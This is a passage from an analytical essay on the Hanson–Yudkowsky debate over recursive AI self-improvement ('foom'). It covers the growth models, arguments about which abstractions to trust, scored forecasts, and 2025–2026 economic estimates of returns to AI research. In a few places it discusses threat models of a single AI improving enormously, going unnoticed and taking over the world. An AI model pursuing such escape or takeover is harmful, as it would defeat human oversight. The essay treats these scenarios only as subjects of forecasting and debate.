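| constant | t | no speedup |
| √y | t²/4 | accelerates, but never becomes infinite |
| y | eᵗ | exponential growth |
| y² | 1/(C − t) | infinite at date C |
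| eʸ | −ln(C − t) | infinite at date C |

Yudkowsky told Hanson that a loop of this kind "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded, and that this is why a program that optimizes itself once doesn't foom. He also said that the recursive version would be slower than the original if returns were sublinear. The square-root case is a counterexample, because researchers who start at human speed pull ahead of the original timetable, though they never reach infinite speed.

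He did not believe in the infinity either, since physics doesn't allow unlimited computation in finite time. If Moore's Law would have stalled for ten years from 2020 in a human world, the uploads would also need ten years of their own time to get past the obstacle. Starting at human speed in late 2008, they would be about eight doublings faster when they reached it, so the stall would last around two weeks by an outside clock.

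Yudkowsky meant the scenario to illustrate how a sustained loop changes the shape of a curve, and he wrote of the whole scenario, "All this isn't really going to happen." It left out the option of running more researchers as computing got cheaper, as well as any explanation of how a civilization would come to live on its chips. It also dealt only with faster minds, whereas he expected the largest effects from smarter ones.

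Even as an illustration, it assumes that no slow step remains. Suppose each doubling also required six months of construction that faster thinking could not shorten. The doubling time would fall toward six months and stay there, which is the kind of jump to a faster steady rate that Hanson expected. Yudkowsky ruled this out by giving the researchers robots and sensors that speed up along with the chips. Harris's comment raises another problem. If better chips were already speeding up chip research, the historical curve includes part of the feedback, and replacing t with y counts that part twice. That earlier feedback had produced an ordinary exponential, perhaps because each improvement was harder to find than the last.

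Hanson replied that the model was "extremely stark" and omitted items found in even the simplest growth models. He also asked what separated a "tremendous" influence of one kind of growth on another from a merely "fractional" one. He said he could see how to define the difference in a very simple model but not in a realistic one.

### Who may judge

In "True Sources of Disagreement" (8 December), Yudkowsky compared the two models. Neither had a precedent, both gave results very unlike the present world, and most economists would probably dismiss both. Setting aside the conclusions and considering only how far experience constrained the mathematics, he thought Hanson's model could at best match his own, because his added fewer new quantities. He suspected that Hanson really objected to his premises or conclusions but was saying "not vetted enough" instead. He could not accept that Hanson's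 scenario had a population of "black boxes" that behaved like humans but cost less, with nobody opening them up to enlarge or redesign the brains.

Hanson answered that he had given detailed reasons too. For instance, he said a research laboratory trades off its workers' speed against their pay and experience, so a model in which Intel cares only about speed "misses an awful lot". He thought most of the blog's readers could not judge which model was better vetted, and that the best judges were the thousands of specialists who had spent decades vetting models of total growth.

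Yudkowsky suggested asking James Miller, the economist who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialized in intelligence and growth. Jones had already seen and liked Hanson's paper, but he and Hanson had not discussed Yudkowsky's concepts. Yudkowsky agreed to let Hanson pass on a reply from Jones by email. He remained wary of the specialists' authority because all their professional experience was with humans, and they had never needed rules for extending it to anything else.

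Both men had a point. Specialists can say which parts of a model have stood up to data, and by that test Hanson's model had the better parts. But specialists had tested those parts on economies in which people did nearly all the thinking, and Hanson had written in the 1998 paper that there seemed to be very little research on the long-term effects of machine intelligence. He was applying old equations to a new kind of economy, and by the standard he gave in the comment thread, its distance from the tested cases should have lowered his confidence too.

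### Dozens of factors

Hanson stated his main objection to Yudkowsky's mathematics in "Wrapping Up" (7 December) and quoted it again three days later in "What Core Argument?". He argued that dozens of factors grow together in a real economy, many of them speeding up others, yet "usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can get growth to infinity by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out diminishing returns and all the other factors. For a real foom, in his view, this feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything working against it.

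This is a good reason not to believe a two-variable model, and the long record of fairly steady growth supports it. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because one of the factors in that record was a human workforce that could grow only slowly. Hanson's learning-by-doing equations show how much can depend on that factor. We can't tell from the past whether some other slow factor would take its place.

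Hanson thought the more important disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. The growth models don't help answer that question, since each treats a whole economy as a single unit. He distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If AIs improved mainly by adding content, and developers shared it, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project taking over. To take over through architecture alone, a project would need a dense series of powerful insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

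In "What Core Argument?" Hanson put the required growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, within roughly a week, which is less than three hours per doubling. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant this. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology, and more growth after that. Hanson explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output, and that an AI able to take over the world would need about ten orders of magnitude just to go from matching one human to matching all humans.

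Yudkowsky also clarified that he was claiming only that evolution had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, not that mind design never did. For gains beyond human intelligence, he relied on the visible flaws in human thought. He argued that scientists spend so little of their mental effort on key insights that correcting these flaws could speed up the cognitive part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson didn't see how this followed. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

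## Later tests of the competing abstractions, 2011 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom again in late June 2011, this time in person, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than first movers had in the farming and industrial revolutions, and Hanson argued against this. Votes for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 to 32, and votes for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33. Hanson called this a win, though he added that contrarians usually win such debates.

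Hanson's summary of his position, "Debating Yudkowsky" (3 July 2011), did not mention vetting. He now thought the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting big ones, and offered another explanation of the facts behind several of them. Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson attributed this to culture, which he thought does little for a species until the species can copy and keep enough of it, and then does a great deal. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Hanson replied that this could result from people choosing partners like themselves, or from some general feature of brain chemistry.

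Hanson's appeal to culture uses the argument of "Underconstrained Abstractions" against Yudkowsky, although Hanson didn't describe it that way. The argument works well against the chimpanzee comparison, but Hanson offered no test that would favor culture over architecture, so he showed only that Yudkowsky's explanation wasn't the only one possible.

Hanson returned to vetting abstractions in "Foom Debate, Again" (18 February 2013). The previous June, Yudkowsky had complained about "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favorite set of past cases and won't consider any other, and he cited Hanson's use of farming and industry as an example. Hanson answered that he had never claimed there was a hidden law. He drew only a weak starting estimate from the three past jumps in growth, which he now thought had come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He still thought that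 one more factor, after dozens had come and gone, was unlikely to cause foom.

Hanson also came closer to stating the criterion Yudkowsky had asked for in 2008. He preferred abstractions "found useful by a substantial intellectual community working on related problems". An outsider can at least check whether a community uses a concept, but the criterion doesn't help when the community finds several rival concepts useful, which was Yudkowsky's original complaint. Hanson did say when he would relax it, writing that people should rely mostly on the older concepts "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

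### Yudkowsky looks for data

In 2008 Hanson asked for literature showing that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns on brains. Yudkowsky gave a much fuller answer in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), a long paper about how much an AI would gain by working to improve itself. He argued that the record of hominid brain sizes, tools and campfires looks like steady or slightly accelerating progress, when progress should have slowed if better brains had become much harder to find.

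One objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown much stronger over the same period, so that each gain took more selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. With a 0.01% advantage, the chance is one in 5,000 and the time is about 184,000 generations. By Yudkowsky's count, only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so if each improvement had brought only a tiny benefit, very little evolution would have occurred.

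This is a real constraint, and a better one than comparing two species alone, but it limits how small the gains in fitness can have been, not the gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky recognized that the two can differ, since a slight mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest. He thought only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would yield diminishing returns. But Hanson's explanation from culture isn't especially baroque, and it also allows small changes in the brain to have large effects on fitness.

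Yudkowsky's treatment of science has the same difficulty. He judged that adding people to a field speeds it up very little, and he blamed human institutions: old scientists who won't change their minds, organizations with room for only a few "heroes", and bureaucracies that back the wrong work. An AI spread over more hardware might have none of these problems. But the record of human science also fits another explanation, that research is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. If that is the reason, the AI would be slowed too. Yudkowsky admitted that the sociology of science was not really his field.

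He also tried to estimate how much computing power an AI would need to compete with humanity. Seven billion brains at 10¹⁶ operations per second each come to roughly 10²⁶ operations per second, but he thought very little of that was applied to any scientific problem. For example, a chess program running at 2.8 billion operations per second was far better than Garry Kasparov, even though his brain, by the same estimate, had more than three million times as much computing power. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough hardware to match the computing power humanity applies to the relevant problems.

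### Research effort behind Moore's Law

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* in 2020. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep technical progress steady.

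That is a problem for Yudkowsky's 2008 model of researchers who run on the chips they design, because it included how long engineers had been thinking but left out how many of them there were. If their number kept rising, each doubling of chip speed took more thought than the one before, and his exponential rule overestimated the gains from further thought.

The explosion could still happen even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort doubled every ten years while chip speed doubled every eighteen months. Each doubling of total research would then have produced nearly seven doublings of speed, and a fixed group of researchers running on their own chips would still reach infinite speed in the equations. If effort had doubled every year, each doubling of total research would have produced only two-thirds of a doubling of speed, and the researchers would accelerate but never reach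 infinite speed. The outcome depends on the return to research, meaning how many times a technology doubles when the total research behind it doubles once. In this simple model, speed reaches infinity only if the return is above one. Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that the return is limited, but not whether it is above one.

### Who had predicted better

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he had predicted. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler architecture and a wider range of abilities than he had told Hanson to expect. He also said that AI had improved a great deal without improving itself, and that he could now imagine systems somewhat above human level before any foom began. This progress supports his view that ability can rise quickly, but it doesn't support his main reason for expecting that,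 which was recursive self-improvement. In 2008 he had also listed extra hardware as a separate route.

That September the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Yudkowsky that he was relying on a single powerful abstraction. In 2008 it had been recursive self-improvement, and now it was consequentialism, the idea that a capable system chooses actions for their expected results. Ngo thought both ideas become much messier when applied to the real world, and that in both cases Yudkowsky had predicted a sudden jump with few intermediate stages. As Ngo summarized the reply, Yudkowsky said he had never claimed that self-improvement was how AI would reach human-level generality. When Ngo pressed him for predictions made in advance, Yudkowsky said that for general optimizers "we have only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans. He said people who refused to reason from those two would use other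 theories without admitting it.

He may be right about that. But by his own 2008 argument, many abstractions fit two cases equally well, so two cases are a poor basis for great confidence in any one abstraction.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), searched the debate volume for forecasts that later events could settle. For each, the author asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five forecasts seemed fairly easy to judge.

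| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or emulated brains come first? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
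| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The last row has the clearest evidence. Yudkowsky guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI successes come mostly when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, which is a fair description of the following decade. The author concluded that Hanson did slightly better overall and that his policy of relying on tested abstractions "holds up pretty well". The author also searched the volume for Yudkowsky's claim about simple architectures and found nothing so definite.

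Readers disputed some of these calls in the comments. One thought the third row should go to Yudkowsky, because it seemed nearly impossible for two language models to exchange what they had learned. A second agreed, because developers mostly trained each new system from scratch. The author had in mind reusing parts of one network in another and merging networks by averaging their weights. Overall, the second commenter thought Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the whole world.

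Hanson believed that an AI would need a vast stock of accumulated human knowledge, and he expected people to enter it by hand, as they did for Cyc. The most general systems of 2023 did need such a stock, but they got it by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson's abstraction therefore did well even though his application of it failed, a possibility Yudkowsky had warned of in "Underconstrained Abstractions". AlphaGo Zero was a good example for Yudkowsky's side, since in 2017 it learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson considered that weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge.

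The tally supports Hanson's rule for forecasts over ten or fifteen years, though it covers only five questions, two of which overlap heavily. It is weak evidence about foom, because the rule is most likely to fail when something has no close precedent, and all five questions concerned a period in which people still did nearly all the research.

In a public debate in 2024, Hanson still put the chance of the full foom disaster below 1%. He reached this estimate by listing about seven conditions that would all have to hold, including that one system improves enormously, that nobody notices in time, and that no other AI opposes it. Seven independent conditions at even odds would give 0.8%, but these are linked, because a system that had improved that much would also be harder to notice and to stop.

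His opponent asked him Yudkowsky's old question about the dawn of humanity. In 2008 Hanson had said that an observer might not have had enough evidence to forecast well. Now he said that someone who looked at the early culture of proto-humans could have foreseen faster growth, though probably not that it would come in steps. That is a better answer, but it assumes the observer would have known to watch culture, which had not mattered much before then. Hanson was watching the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and said he would need a theory before he tracked anything else.

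### Thought or equipment

The three readings of Moore's Law had left open whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) took up this question for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If it can, a large population of AI researchers might speed up progress without new chips. Otherwise, they will produce ideas faster than they can test them.

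Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They measured how strongly research computing per employee responded to this change, which gives the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above one means that computing and researchers can replace each other fairly easily, while a value below one means that each is of limited use without the other.

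Their first version counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts the experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

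Data from the same labs over the same years therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on whether one counts computing power or experiments. This is almost the underconstraint Yudkowsky described. If one counts computing power, an explosion driven by software alone is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If one counts experiments, it would need algorithms to improve at an accelerating rate even with a fixed human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

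The data are too rough to choose between the two regressions. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for how computing was split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts the same series on both sides of the second regression, which probably helps explain its very close fit. The first regression has better data, but adding the size of the training runs completely changed its result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count.

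### The feedback loop in 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to directly measure Yudkowsky's loop, in which AI improves the research that produces the next AI. Both add the loop to the kind of growth economics that Hanson recommended, so whether it explodes depends on numbers that someone could in principle measure.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is one. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must in turn triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

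The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That is a 9% productivity gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. One sign of this is that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

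The conclusion is sensitive to the first assumption, that efficiency triples each year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Estimates for the whole of model development range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. With a tenfold gain and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than it looks.

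Cunningham and colleagues also give two formulas that show the problem. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training, capability could equal A × T, or it could equal T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. The two formulas give the same results as long as T is larger than A. But if AI research then improved algorithms quickly while the supply of chips stayed fixed, capability would keep rising under the first formula and stop rising under the second once A reached T.

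Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing algorithms on small and large training runs. They found that most of the progress had come at large scale, which counts against the simple product. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found a different kind.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, to adding up all research labor into one quantity. Doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the best AI researchers in the world. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. An explosion requires a return above one on both,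 because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

His central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew a random value for every input to reflect its uncertainty, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. That calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which is a possibility in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Including such shortages could only lower the figure.

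Hanson expected feedback to produce steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected it either to fizzle out or to explode. An efficiency return of 1.07 is too close to the dividing line to support either view. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.
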